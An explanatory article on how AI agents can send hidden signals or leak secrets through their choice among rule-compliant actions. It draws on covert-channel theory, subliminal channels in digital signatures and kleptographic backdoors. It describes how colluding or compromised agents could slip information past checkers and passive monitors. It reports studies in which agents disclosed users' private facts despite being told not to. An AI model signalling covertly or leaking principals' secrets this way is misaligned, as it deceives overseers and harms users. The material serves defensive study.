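# Hidden signalling by AI agents through the choice among policy-compliant actions

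## The setting: agents, rules and permitted choices

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, such as reading documents, comparing offers, writing to other parties and placing orders. Whoever deploys an agent gives it rules, but these often leave it several permitted actions to choose from. If its choice depends on confidential information, anyone who sees the action may learn something about that information, even though the agent broke no rule and never wrote the information down. Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, first in ordinary programs on shared machines, then in cryptographic devices, and recently in AI agents.

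### Parties and terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation that the agent works for and that sets the rules. A *checker*, which can be a clerk, a script or another model, tests each proposed action against the rules and blocks those that fail. A *passive monitor* watches what the agent sends out and may raise an alarm, but does not change what is sent. The *receiver* is whoever observes the action and may draw conclusions from it. It may be the agent's accomplice or just a website that keeps an access log.

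The *policy* is the set of rules as the checker applies them, which may cover less than the principal intended. For example, a principal may want "the best supplier", but if the checker can only compare prices, the policy covers only prices. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means the function by which a system picks its actions.) A *compliant action* is one that passes every check, and the agent's *choice set* is all the compliant actions open to it in a given situation. The *private state* is what the agent knows and the receiver is not meant to learn. Here, "knows" means only that the information is in the agent's context or memory and can affect what it does.

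Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement mathematically in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. The environment draws a private state S. The agent observes S and emits a message Z with probability Q(z | s), which may depend on the state. The receiver then acts on Z without seeing S. Q covers everything that affects the message, which for a language model includes the prompt, the random sampling of words and any selection among drafts. Their example is a personal assistant that can read its user's health records and hands a routine job to a cloud-based agent. Whether a record contains a particular diagnosis is part of the private state, because the cloud agent does not need to know it. They compare their monitor to the warden in Gustavus Simmons's prisoners' problem, a cryptography puzzle in which the warden reads the prisoners' messages but does not alter them.

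### Eight quotes at the same price

Suppose a manufacturer tells its purchasing agent to order packing crates. The policy has three rules: the supplier must be on an approved list, delivery must take no more than two weeks, and the price must be no higher than any other eligible quote. Eight suppliers meet all three rules, each quoting the same price. The agent has also read in its work mailbox that the manufacturer may be about to be sold, which the suppliers are not supposed to know.

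The choice set contains eight quotes, any one of which is enough to prove to the checker that a compliant purchase exists. Each quote is a *witness*, meaning a piece of evidence that shows a claim to be true. The checker accepts all eight equally, so the policy leaves the choice to the agent.

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) provides a way to measure how much that selection could reveal. It treats a message as one item selected from a set of possible items and sets aside what the item means. That abstraction suits the example because a supplier's name has nothing to do with the sale of a company but can still carry information about it. When all the items are equally likely, the information in one selection is the logarithm of their number, measured in *bits* if the logarithm is base 2. A teletype with 32 symbols carries at most five bits per symbol, and a choice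 among eight quotes carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Shannon calls the teletype figure a maximum because the rate a channel actually reaches depends on the source that feeds it.

Two further quantities make the point exact. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about something before anyone looks:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If a sale is as likely as not, the entropy of the secret is 1 bit. If outsiders give a sale only a 10% chance, it is about 0.47 bits, because they already have a good guess. *Mutual information* is the part of this uncertainty that an observation removes on average. Write A for the agent's choice of supplier and H(S | A) for the uncertainty about the secret that remains once an observer has seen the choice. Then

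I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This is the usual measure of *leakage*. It is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A | S), and it cannot exceed the entropy of either the secret or the choice. One order for crates can therefore reveal at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no secret. An order can reveal the full 3 bits only if the secret has at least eight possible values, such as which of eight equally likely plants the company will close.

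The leakage is zero exactly when the choice does not depend on the secret. An agent that picks a supplier with a fair eight-sided die makes a choice with 3 bits of entropy but leaks nothing, so an unpredictable choice is not in itself suspicious. An agent that always takes the first quote to arrive also leaks nothing, provided that the order of arrival is unrelated to the secret. Real agents have such habits. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offered buying agents in a simulated market three identical businesses and varied only their position in the list. The small model Qwen3-4B took the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third-listed contractor 66.7% of the time. The order in which proposals arrived had a stronger effect. Across the models tested, agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. These habits are bad for competition,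 but they do not leak the secret if the order is unrelated to it.

An agent can also leak an amount between zero and the maximum by favouring some permitted choices without always making them. Suppose four of the eight suppliers offer contracts with short notice periods, which are useful to a company about to be sold. If a sale is pending, the agent picks one of those four three times in four; if not, one time in four. If a sale is initially as likely as not, a single order leaks about 0.19 bits, and an observer who sees a short-notice contract should raise their estimate of the probability of a sale from 50% to 75%. The evidence accumulates over repeated orders if the secret stays the same. Five short-notice orders in a row, each picked independently, would bring the odds to 243 to 1 in favour of a sale.

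All these figures are for an observer who knows how the agent's choices depend on the secret. A supplier who hasn't noticed this dependence learns less, so mutual information is best read as an upper limit on what a receiver can learn.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The purchasing agent is a modern case of the *confinement problem*, which Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The problem is how to prevent a program from leaking confidential data that it is allowed to read. A customer's program calls a service program that belongs to somebody else, and the service needs some of the customer's confidential data to do its work, as a tax calculator needs the customer's income. Lampson assumed that designers already knew well enough how to stop the service from reading data it had no right to. Leaks of data it may read are harder to detect. If the service computes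 wrong answers, the customer has evidence and a claim for restitution, but passing the data to the service's owner generally leaves no sign.

Lampson listed several ways a service could leak a customer's data. The crude ones were to keep the data until the service's owner next called it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to one of the owner's other programs. More subtly, the service could vary the load it put on the machine, and another program could observe the effect on performance. The bill is another subtle channel. The owner needs a copy to collect payment, and the service calculates the amount, so the amount can encode information about the customer. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", though eliminating it would take further measures.

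Lampson called total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, quite impractical because it would rule out even ordinary operating system services, which can leak. A milder rule lets the confined program call others that are either trusted or confined themselves. Neither rule stops leaks through the bill, which has to reach the owner. Lampson therefore proposed *masking*, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into such channels, so the customer writes the bill. Lampson granted that this looks absurd at first, but pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes specifications from which the customer can calculate what it owes, the customer sends a purchase order for that amount, and the vendor may turn it down. A trusted intermediary could do the calculation automatically. The service can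 still refuse, and if it decides after seeing the data, its choice to accept or refuse can leak up to one bit.

Masking a program's effect on the load of a machine is harder. The operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity, and Lampson warned that this could take a lot of resources. Lampson also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The less demanding advice, for a customer willing to tolerate some leakage, was to bound the capacity of the remaining channels. Others adopted this approach, and a later guide to covert channel analysis, one of the US government's computer-security manuals known as *The Rainbow Books*, has one chapter on estimating a channel's bandwidth and another on eliminating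 or otherwise handling it.

In the crate purchase, the manufacturer is the customer, the agent is the service, the order is the bill, and whoever sees the order corresponds to the service's owner. Masking would require the manufacturer to decide in advance which of several tied quotes wins. That is easy for crates but much harder for work in which the principal cannot tell what the right answer would have been. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) analyses such a case, in which the billing routine is part of a proprietary program that the customer can neither inspect nor run, and the customer can judge only whether a bill is roughly plausible. The leakage is still guaranteed to be at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages, which is 60 bits for twenty crate orders like those described above. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents with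 learned behaviour routinely put their principals in this position, because nobody has a complete specification to certify them against, and adds that limiting the number of leaked bits does not necessarily limit the harm.

Lampson's terms differ slightly from what became standard. He calls the bill a "legitimate" channel and reserves "covert" for things not meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert channel* more broadly, as any unintended or unauthorised channel that lets two cooperating entities transfer information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. The bill fits that definition. So does a choice among tied quotes if the agent and supplier are cooperating, because the order is meant to tell the supplier what to deliver, not to convey information through the choice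 between equal quotes.

### Neighbouring phenomena

A *side channel* does not need the cooperation that NIST's definition requires. A burglar can infer from a dark house that the owners are away, though they did not mean to signal it. Agents also leak information in this way, and the best evidence so far is in *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, an agent reads a private fact about its user on one website and then does a job on a second website, where every option completes the job. In one scenario, the agent learns that the user is a trade union officer and then signs the user up for a community event, either through one of several organisations, including the union, or through none. The user has told the agent beforehand not to reveal personal details to any website. Across 7,630 sessions with six models, agents took the option that matched the secret 61.1%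 of the time. They took a given option only 1.2% of the time when they held a different secret, and the researchers shuffled the options for every session, so neither a preferred option nor a preferred position explains the result.

Whether those agents broke the rules depends on the checker. They went against the user's instruction as most people would read it, but a checker that looked for completed jobs and for personal details typed into forms would have passed them. The websites were simple and synthetic, and the agents kept their whole history in context, so the rate on real sites could well differ. It is harder to explain away that agents gave the fact away in 56.7% of the sessions in which they had written in their own memory that they must not share it.

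An agent can leak information even when no instruction is involved. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of a consumer described in words, with no budget mentioned. A second model read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most this consumer would pay. For targets from $50 to $500, the estimate rose by about a dollar for each dollar increase in the target. Removing every mention of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the transcript barely weakened this link, because the agent revealed the figure by shopping as that person would. When the agent had a confidential dollar budget and no description, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

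Mutual information does not depend on intent, so a remedy that caps it limits both accidental and deliberate signalling. Intent still matters because a sender that wants to get a message out may adapt to the remedy.

*Steganography* in text hides a message in the wording of an innocent document, as when an agent phrases a weather report so that an accomplice can recover a password from it. It works like the crate order, except that the agent chooses among an enormous number of acceptable phrasings instead of eight suppliers. In *open collusion*, agents exchange unhidden messages that a monitor can find, as when two bidding agents write to each other to fix a price. In *tacit coordination*, agents send no messages. For example, two sellers' agents that have never been in contact both ask $100 because it is a round number. Buyers may suffer, but neither agent has learnt anything private about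 the other, so the leakage is zero.

*Subliminal learning* is distinct from hidden signalling, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve outputs that pass every check. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that was not in the plain numerical format. They then trained a "student" model on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. It also depended on training, since putting the same numbers into a model's prompt did not change its preferences. The trait passes through changes to the student's weights, whereas a supplier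 sees only a purchase order and can learn about the sale only by working out how the agent chooses.

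## Why obeying every rule does not rule out a signal

An agent that breaks no rule can still send a signal if four premises hold together:

1. The choice set has more than one member.
2. The agent's choice may depend on the private state.
3. The receiver can see which member the agent chose.
4. The receiver can interpret the choice, because it knows or can guess how the agent's choices vary with the private state.

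The argument does not assume that the agent breaks any rule. Rules matter to it only because they reduce the number of actions the agent can choose from, and if at least two remain, the agent can signal by choosing between them. This shows that a channel exists, but an agent that could let a secret affect its choice may never do so.

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) gives a similar list for processes that share a computer. A covert storage channel needs an attribute of some resource that both processes can reach, a way for the sender to change it, a way for the receiver to detect the change, and a mechanism for starting the exchange and keeping events in order. A file lock can provide such an attribute, since one process is supposed to lock a file before writing to it and another is allowed to check whether the file is locked. Kemmerer could find shared attributes by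 going through a system's operations one at a time and filling in a table, but working out how two processes might coordinate their use of a lock took "imagination and insight". Agents present the same difficulty. An engineer can usually establish whether an agent has a choice, what it has read and who sees the result, but whether a receiver can interpret the choice depends on what the receiver knows.

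A defender needs to make only one premise false. Canonicalisation replaces all acceptable outputs that mean the same thing with one fixed form, so the choice set has only one member. A defender can stop the choice from depending on the private state by keeping the private facts from the agent, or by using a public random value to make the choice. Rerandomisation replaces the agent's output with a fresh, equally valid one, as reverse firewalls do for cryptographic proofs, so the receiver never sees the agent's own choice. A defender can't dependably make the last premise false, because they don't control what the receiver knows. A passive monitor may catch or deter a sender, but it makes none of the four premises false.

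### Why checking single actions is not enough

Suppose an agent arranges a call between its principal and an outside consultant. The policy requires a free slot in working hours this week, and only Tuesday at ten and Thursday at ten qualify. The agent has also read whether the principal will renew the consultant's contract. In two otherwise identical runs, the agent books Tuesday when the principal will not renew the contract and Thursday when the principal will.

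Both bookings pass every check, and only comparing them shows that the day depends on the contract. If the agent had booked Tuesday in both runs, the Tuesday booking would have revealed nothing. A checker cannot tell from that booking alone whether it reveals anything, because that depends on what the agent would have done if the secret had been different. An agent that chooses at random could also produce two different bookings by chance, so testing such an agent requires comparing frequencies over many runs.

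Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. To apply the definition, take any sequence w of commands to a machine, delete the commands that came from group G, and run the machine again. G does not interfere with a user u if u sees the same output both times:

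output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands, for every w

For example, suppose a file did not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting it do not interfere with a certain user. The file must then always appear to that user not to exist, whatever other users have done with it. The condition covers every possible sequence of commands, so it is a property of the machine rather than of a particular session. Goguen and Meseguer's machines are deterministic. For an agent that chooses at random, the counterpart is the condition for zero leakage, which requires that in the same public circumstances, the probability of each action does not depend on the secret.

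*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes rules that can be checked one run at a time from requirements that can only be checked by considering runs together. It represents a system by its *traces*, the records of all its possible runs. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. Access control is a trace property because every operation must fall within the requester's rights, which a checker can verify from the record of a single run. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems. Noninterference is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system has. The same is true of a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner,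 2025) gives robustness as another requirement that cannot be judged from single runs.

Compliance is thus a trace property, while secrecy is a hyperproperty. An example from Clarkson and Schneider shows how a system can comply with its specification and still leak a secret. The specification allows the system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. A system that always outputs the secret bit also meets this specification, but it reveals the secret completely. Programmers routinely narrow a loose specification until a computer can run it, which always preserves the specification's trace properties but not always its hyperproperties. A policy that allows several actions is like the loose specification, and each agent that obeys it narrows it in its own way, so showing that the policy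 is harmless doesn't show that the agent is harmless.

The example covers only which outputs are possible, not how probable they are. If the secret bit were a fair coin toss and the original system picked each of its three options with equal probability, its output would match the secret two times out of three and would already leak about 0.08 bits.

Pandey and colleagues construct a version in which the probabilities match as well. Two senders read incident reports and direct each incident to one of 16 equally likely destinations. Every message names the correct destination and contains one extra binary field that the task does not need. One sender fills the field by tossing a fair coin, while the other copies in an unrelated private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each combination of destination, message and receiver's action is equally probable with either sender, so no amount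 of data on these three can distinguish the senders. Yet the coin-tossing sender's messages carry 4 bits about the private state, and the copying sender's carry 5.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and halt it when it is about to violate a requirement. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a mechanism can enforce only requirements that can be checked on each run separately, so it cannot enforce exactly the absence of information flow. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents all information flow, but may then halt runs that would have leaked nothing. For instance, a rule against sending any message after reading a file also stops messages that have nothing to do with the file.

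Someone who can experiment with the system is in a better position than a passive monitor. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if two runs are always enough to expose a violation of a requirement, one can verify the requirement by checking an ordinary trace property of two copies of the system running side by side. For an agent, the practical equivalent would be to change the secret, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes.

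### The choice of witness

A valid proof, schedule or solution shows that a claim is true, but not why the agent chose it over other valid ones. Suppose an agent has to fit a school's exams into three days so that no pupil has two exams on the same day. Reordering the days turns any valid timetable into five other valid ones, so there are at least six. If the days are otherwise equivalent, the choice among these six can carry up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. A checker that looks only for clashes will accept all six.

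The timetable is an instance of a standard mathematical problem, colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Lepinski, Micali and shelat use this problem in *Fair-Zero Knowledge* to show the limits of their own method. The paper is about *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual guarantee protects an honest prover against a verifier who tries to learn more, but it does not stop a dishonest prover from helping one verifier at the expense of the others.

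Lepinski and colleagues give the example of an auctioneer who sells a series of identical lithographs. Bidders announce encrypted bids, and after each sale the auctioneer proves in zero knowledge who won, so that the amounts stay secret during the later sales. Even if everybody watches closely, the auctioneer can pass information about the bids to a favoured bidder by choosing among valid proofs. Some of that choice comes from witnesses, the secret values that show a claim is true, since a prover who knows several witnesses has several valid proofs to choose from. Lepinski and colleagues therefore restrict their method to claims for which the prover can find only one witness, which they consider a mild restriction in cryptography. The rest of the choice comes from the random numbers that a zero-knowledge proof requires. They confine the randomness to a set-up phase, before anyone knows which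 statements the prover will have to prove. After that, each witness yields exactly one acceptable proof, and any verifier can check that the prover used it.

That scheme needs each verifier to send the prover a sealed physical envelope. Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, in *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, replaced the envelopes with a single published message from each party. If either party is honest during the set-up, no efficient cheater can later produce a second exchange that an outside observer would accept. Their example is a government computer that picks up malware after an honest set-up. They show that if both parties cheat from the beginning, the guarantee is impossible except for claims that a computer could decide quickly without a proof.

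The choice among valid answers can also leak information when nobody intends to signal. In *How Should We Solve Search Problems Privately?*, Beimel, Malkin and colleagues describe a server that answers a query with the name of one person in its database who meets some condition. If the server always gives the alphabetically first such person, the client learns that nobody earlier in the alphabet meets the condition. If it picks at random, each answer reveals less, but a client who repeats the query will collect more of the names. One compromise is to pick at random once and give the same answer whenever the query is repeated.

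At a minimum, Beimel and colleagues require that two databases with the same set of correct answers produce indistinguishable outputs. They think most applications need a stronger requirement, because the outputs could still leak the whole set of correct answers. An agent is in the server's position when the actions it can choose from depend on private data. Its choice can then reveal something about that data, even if it follows a mechanical rule.

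### Are equally good options rare?

Exact ties, such as eight suppliers quoting the same price, are unusual, but an agent can have a real choice without one. The choice set contains everything the checker accepts, which may include options slightly worse than the best. Ties also multiply when a task takes several steps. On a four-by-four grid of squares, an agent that moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, has 20 equally short paths from one corner to the opposite one.

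In *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021) measured how much an agent can convey through its moves while it carries out an unrelated task. On a grid where the agent earned the full reward by reaching the far corner within eight steps, its moves could identify one of 128 messages with little or no loss of reward. They also tested two larger tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole) and playing the video game Pong. The messages were random black-and-white images of 256 pixels for Cartpole and 484 for Pong. At the best settings, the receiver recovered every pixel and the agent still earned the maximum expected reward.

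On average over all messages, signalling did not reduce the reward below what the same agent would have earned by playing in its usual varied way, though individual messages could reduce it. In a small game from the same work, the sender has three actions, worth 4, 3 and 0 points, and receives one of two equally likely messages. Always taking the best action conveys nothing, but taking the best action for one message and the second-best for the other conveys the full bit and lowers the average reward by half a point. A checker that accepts any action worth at least 3 points would allow both, and if two actions were worth 4 points, the sender could signal without losing any reward.

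Sokota and colleagues designed their sender to communicate, and their receiver knew exactly how the sender made its decisions. Their results therefore measure how much an agent can signal while still performing well, not how often agents do so. That amount also depends on how varied the agent's ordinary behaviour is, and an agent with only one sensible move at each step cannot signal this way without performing worse.

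### Must the choice depend on the secret?

An agent that obeys every rule may still be dishonest and have a motive to signal. Pandey and colleagues mention agents that collude with the receiver and agents that an attacker has compromised, either by tampering with the software or by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Shahriar and colleagues' tests with the union officer also suggest that dependence doesn't require a motive. The objection that honest agents have no motive to signal does refute the stronger claim that compliant agents generally send deliberate signals, but the argument needs only the possibility of dependence.

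A principal could also add a rule that the secret must not affect the choice. An agent that follows this rule will not leak, but a checker that sees one action at a time cannot tell whether the agent has followed it. As Schneider showed, the checker can only enforce a stricter rule, such as "take the first acceptable option in alphabetical order". This works for a short list of suppliers but is much harder to apply to proofs or solutions, because the checker may have no practical way to find the first acceptable one.

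Lepinski and colleagues considered making the prover choose a random seed once and derive every later choice from it. They write that a prover could easily comply, but a verifier could not efficiently check that the prover had done so instead of drawing new random numbers each time.

It is harder to answer the objection that useful choices have to depend on private facts. A travel agent, human or artificial, that books a room for a wheelchair user should look for one without steps, and the hotel may draw conclusions. Pandey and colleagues handle such cases by dividing the private state S into the part R that the task needs and the remainder N. The leakage through a message Z then has two parts:

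I(S; Z) = I(R; Z) + I(N; Z | R)

I(R; Z) measures how much the message reveals about the facts the task needs. In the incident example it is 4 bits, because the message has to name one of 16 destinations. I(N; Z | R) measures how much the message reveals about everything else to somebody who already knows those facts. It is 0 bits for the sender that tosses a coin and 1 bit for the sender that copies the private bit. The objection justifies only I(R; Z), so a defender can aim to remove I(N; Z | R) without making the agent useless.

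Somebody still has to decide which facts the task needs, and reasonable people may disagree. Even when that decision is sound, disclosing the necessary facts can do harm. The request for a room without steps may reveal only what the booking requires and still suggest a diagnosis. Goguen and Meseguer expressly said their approach did not cover this problem of inferring unauthorised information from authorised information.

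### Can the receiver see and interpret the choice?

A defender can sometimes hide the action, for example by having a broker place orders for many clients together, but not when the action has to reach the receiver to work, as a purchase order or a proof does. Adding noise may also help less than one would expect. Sokota and colleagues had the environment replace some of the agent's moves with random ones and showed the receiver only the moves that took place. With 5% of moves replaced, the image the agent sent through its Cartpole moves had barely noticeable errors. In Pong, the image still arrived intact and the agent won about 80% of its games. With half of the moves replaced, the agent could neither do its task properly nor transmit a clear image. This noise harmed the agent's play because it included bad moves as well as good ones. Choosing at random from only the compliant actions would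 keep every action within the rules.

Two agents with no prior arrangement may have trouble establishing what a choice means. In Sokota and colleagues' small game, a sender that always takes the best action gives the receiver no reason to pay attention, and a sender that is ignored gains nothing by signalling. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and agents that learn independently can get stuck in it. Agreeing on a code beforehand removes the problem. Some choices need no code, since anyone can guess what it means when a person signs up through a trade union. A code also doesn't have to be secret. Pandey and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a receiver using a publicly known method of reading messages can recover a private fact perfectly while the distribution of messages for each task stays exactly as it should be. A choice can also be decoded long after it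 was made, by someone who works out how the agent chose and goes back to an old access log.

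## Subliminal channels and kleptographic backdoors in cryptography

Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have studied how senders can follow every rule and still send hidden messages. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, presented the problem at the Crypto 83 conference as a story about two prisoners. They are in separate cells and want to escape together, but they can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows these messages only if they are open to inspection and look harmless.

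Simmons's warden does more than read the prisoners' messages, unlike the passive monitor that Pandey and colleagues compare to him. He lets the prisoners write because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged or altered message. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on *authentication*, a way to confirm that a message really came from the other prisoner.

Authentication requires each message to contain something that the receiver expects and a forger cannot supply. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros, encrypted together. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit strings, only 2⁴⁸ end in 16 zeros, so a forger who picks an encrypted string at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding. The warden holds a key that can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so he can confirm that a message contains only the agreed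 text before he passes it on.

Now suppose that each message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The warden decrypts the one he receives and correctly concludes that the text hides nothing. The other prisoner can tell the two forms apart, so he learns one bit from which one arrived. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel* because it is in plain view but may be as hard for outsiders to detect as the cipher is to break.

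In this first version, the prisoners weakened their authentication by sending hidden bits. If they started with r bits of protection against forgery and used l of them for hidden messages, r − l remained. In the example with 16 zeros, one hidden bit doubles the number of encrypted strings that the receiver will accept, which raises the forger's chance of success to one in 32,768.

### Missile silos and spare bits

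The idea of subliminal channels came from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The scheme's messages would have needed digital signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry other information undetectably.

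Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* explains the stakes. Trucks were to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and observers would be unable to tell a loaded truck from an empty one. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one signed bit, missile or no missile. Since log₂ 1,000 is just under 10, ten more bits in a message would be enough to identify the silo it came from. The Soviets could then have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000.

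Some details of this story are doubtful. Klaus Schmeh, writing for ScienceBlogs (2018), found no source for it except Simmons, who wrote it down about twenty years later, partly from old notes he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers questioned whether SALT II, the treaty Schmeh connects with the plan, reduced Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the later MX. According to Schmeh, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, accepted that the leak was possible in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The United States never adopted the moving-missile plan, a decision Simmons attributed to its cost. The connection with arms control is better supported, because Simmons had already written in 1985 that he first conceived the channel as a way of cheating in treaty verification.

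By then Simmons had also found a better place for the hidden channel, in digital signatures. A *digital signature* is a number, or a pair of numbers, that a signer computes from a message and a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Simmons looked at two signature schemes that had just appeared. In both, a message of L bits has a signature of about 2L bits, of which about L protect against forgery. The other L are spare, because every message has about 2ᴸ valid signatures. By choosing among them, the signer could send a hidden message about as long as the open one without making forgery by outsiders any easier. The drawback was that the intended receiver had to know the signer's secret key, and so could forge the signer's signature.

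J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's talk. The other, by Taher ElGamal, is an ancestor of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the US government later adopted as a standard. In 1998, Simmons reported that hidden channels had grown from a couple of bits to potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature in the most popular schemes.

### One valid signature or many

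Some signature schemes have no spare bits. In RSA with a *full-domain hash*, the public key consists of two numbers, N and e. A public function H turns the message m into a number between 0 and N − 1, and a signature σ in the same range is valid if

σᵉ mod N = H(m)

With a properly generated key, raising the numbers from 0 to N − 1 to the power e modulo N only rearranges them, so exactly one σ passes the check for each message. BLS (Boneh–Lynn–Shacham) signatures achieve the same with elliptic curves. The message determines a point on a curve, and the only valid signature is that point multiplied by the secret key, which is a whole number.

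In ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, the signer instead draws a new secret number k for each signature, and practically every permitted k gives a different valid signature. The most widely used curves allow about 2²⁵⁶ values of k, so the choice of signature can carry up to about 256 bits. By comparison, the choice among eight equal quotes for crates can carry 3 bits.

Anderson mentions a civilian risk: whoever issues digital passports could hide the holder's HIV status or criminal record in the signature. The remedy he gives is a completely deterministic scheme, such as RSA, instead of one that uses random numbers, such as DSA. (Some forms of RSA signature do add random numbers, so the name alone settles nothing.) Determinism removes the honest signer's choice, but a dishonest signer is limited only by what the verifier accepts:

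| Scheme | Honest signer's output for a given message | Signatures the verifier accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA with full-domain hash | Always the same | One |
| BLS | Always the same | One |
| ECDSA, random k | Different each time | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| ECDSA, k computed by a fixed rule | Always the same | About 2²⁵⁶ |

An ECDSA signer can promise to compute k from the message and the secret key by a published formula. This avoids the risk that poor random numbers will expose the key, but it gives little protection against hidden signals. An outsider would need the secret key to repeat the calculation and check the promise, and anyone with that key can forge signatures. Asking for two signatures on the same message is a partial test. If the signatures differ, the signer has broken the promise, but if they match, the signer may still have used a fixed rule other than the published one.

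The same difficulty arises with the small USB tokens used to log in to websites. Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2019), in *True2F*, consider loading one secret seed into both the token and the user's browser and deriving all the token's random choices from it. The browser could then recompute everything the token does and notice any deviation. But an attacker who broke into the browser could use the seed to work out all the token's secrets, which defeats the purpose of a separate token. Their own design instead has the browser help produce each signature. With a unique signature scheme, anyone can audit the signer's choice without the secret, because the ordinary public-key check accepts only one signature for each message.

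The uniqueness of signatures applies only once the key exists, so the maker of the device that generates the key may have left a way to recover it. A signer with a unique scheme can also signal by refusing to sign or by delaying.

### Kleptography

Simmons's two prisoners both want the hidden message to get through. Adam Young and Moti Yung instead studied devices that leak their own users' secrets. They were concerned with *black boxes*, cryptographic products that users cannot look inside, such as Capstone, a US government chip of the 1990s. They described the threat in 1996 and in 1997 named its study *kleptography*, from the Greek for "to steal".

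Young and Yung's *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* defines a *kleptographic backdoor* by comparing a device that follows a public specification with a modified one. Both take the same kinds of input and produce outputs that meet the specification, but the modified device's outputs also contain parts of the user's secret key, which the attacker can easily extract. To everyone else, the two devices' outputs must be *polynomially indistinguishable*, meaning no test running in reasonable time can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing.

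The definition also requires that even someone who takes the device apart and fully understands the backdoor can't use it to find the user's past or future keys. This condition separates a kleptographic backdoor from one that is only well hidden. Public-key encryption makes this possible because it uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt. The device contains only the attacker's encrypting key, and the attacker keeps the decrypting key. Examining the outputs doesn't help either, because to anyone without the decrypting key, a well-encrypted secret looks like random numbers, which the honest outputs of many cryptographic devices also contain.

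Young and Yung distinguish three strengths of backdoor. With a weak one, the device's owner, who knows their own private key, may be able to tell the device's output from an honest device's. With a regular one, the owner cannot, as long as the device stays sealed. With a strong one, users who open and study the device between uses still cannot recover the stolen keys. If the device compromises only some later keys, they also cannot tell which ones. Young and Yung also showed that a backdoor can work through a relation between successive outputs, so it does not need a ready-made subliminal channel in any single output.

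They concluded that trust in a sealed device should rest on where it comes from, not on its resistance to tampering. Comparing a suspect product's outputs with those of a trusted copy is no substitute for knowing the product's origin. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) emphasise in *Cliptography* that crippling attacks are possible even when the outputs are indistinguishable from those of a secure reference implementation.

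### Dual EC DRBG

The best-known suspected backdoor of this kind is in Dual EC DRBG, a *random bit generator* that NIST included in its 2006 recommendations. A random bit generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers, which other programs use for keys and other values that have to be unpredictable. Dual EC DRBG relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the NIST standard printed them without showing how they were chosen.

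In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number connecting them. With that number and a small amount of the generator's output, they could work out its internal state and predict its later output. Without the number, nobody could practically tell from the output that this was possible. Shumow and Ferguson did not allege that anyone had kept such a number.

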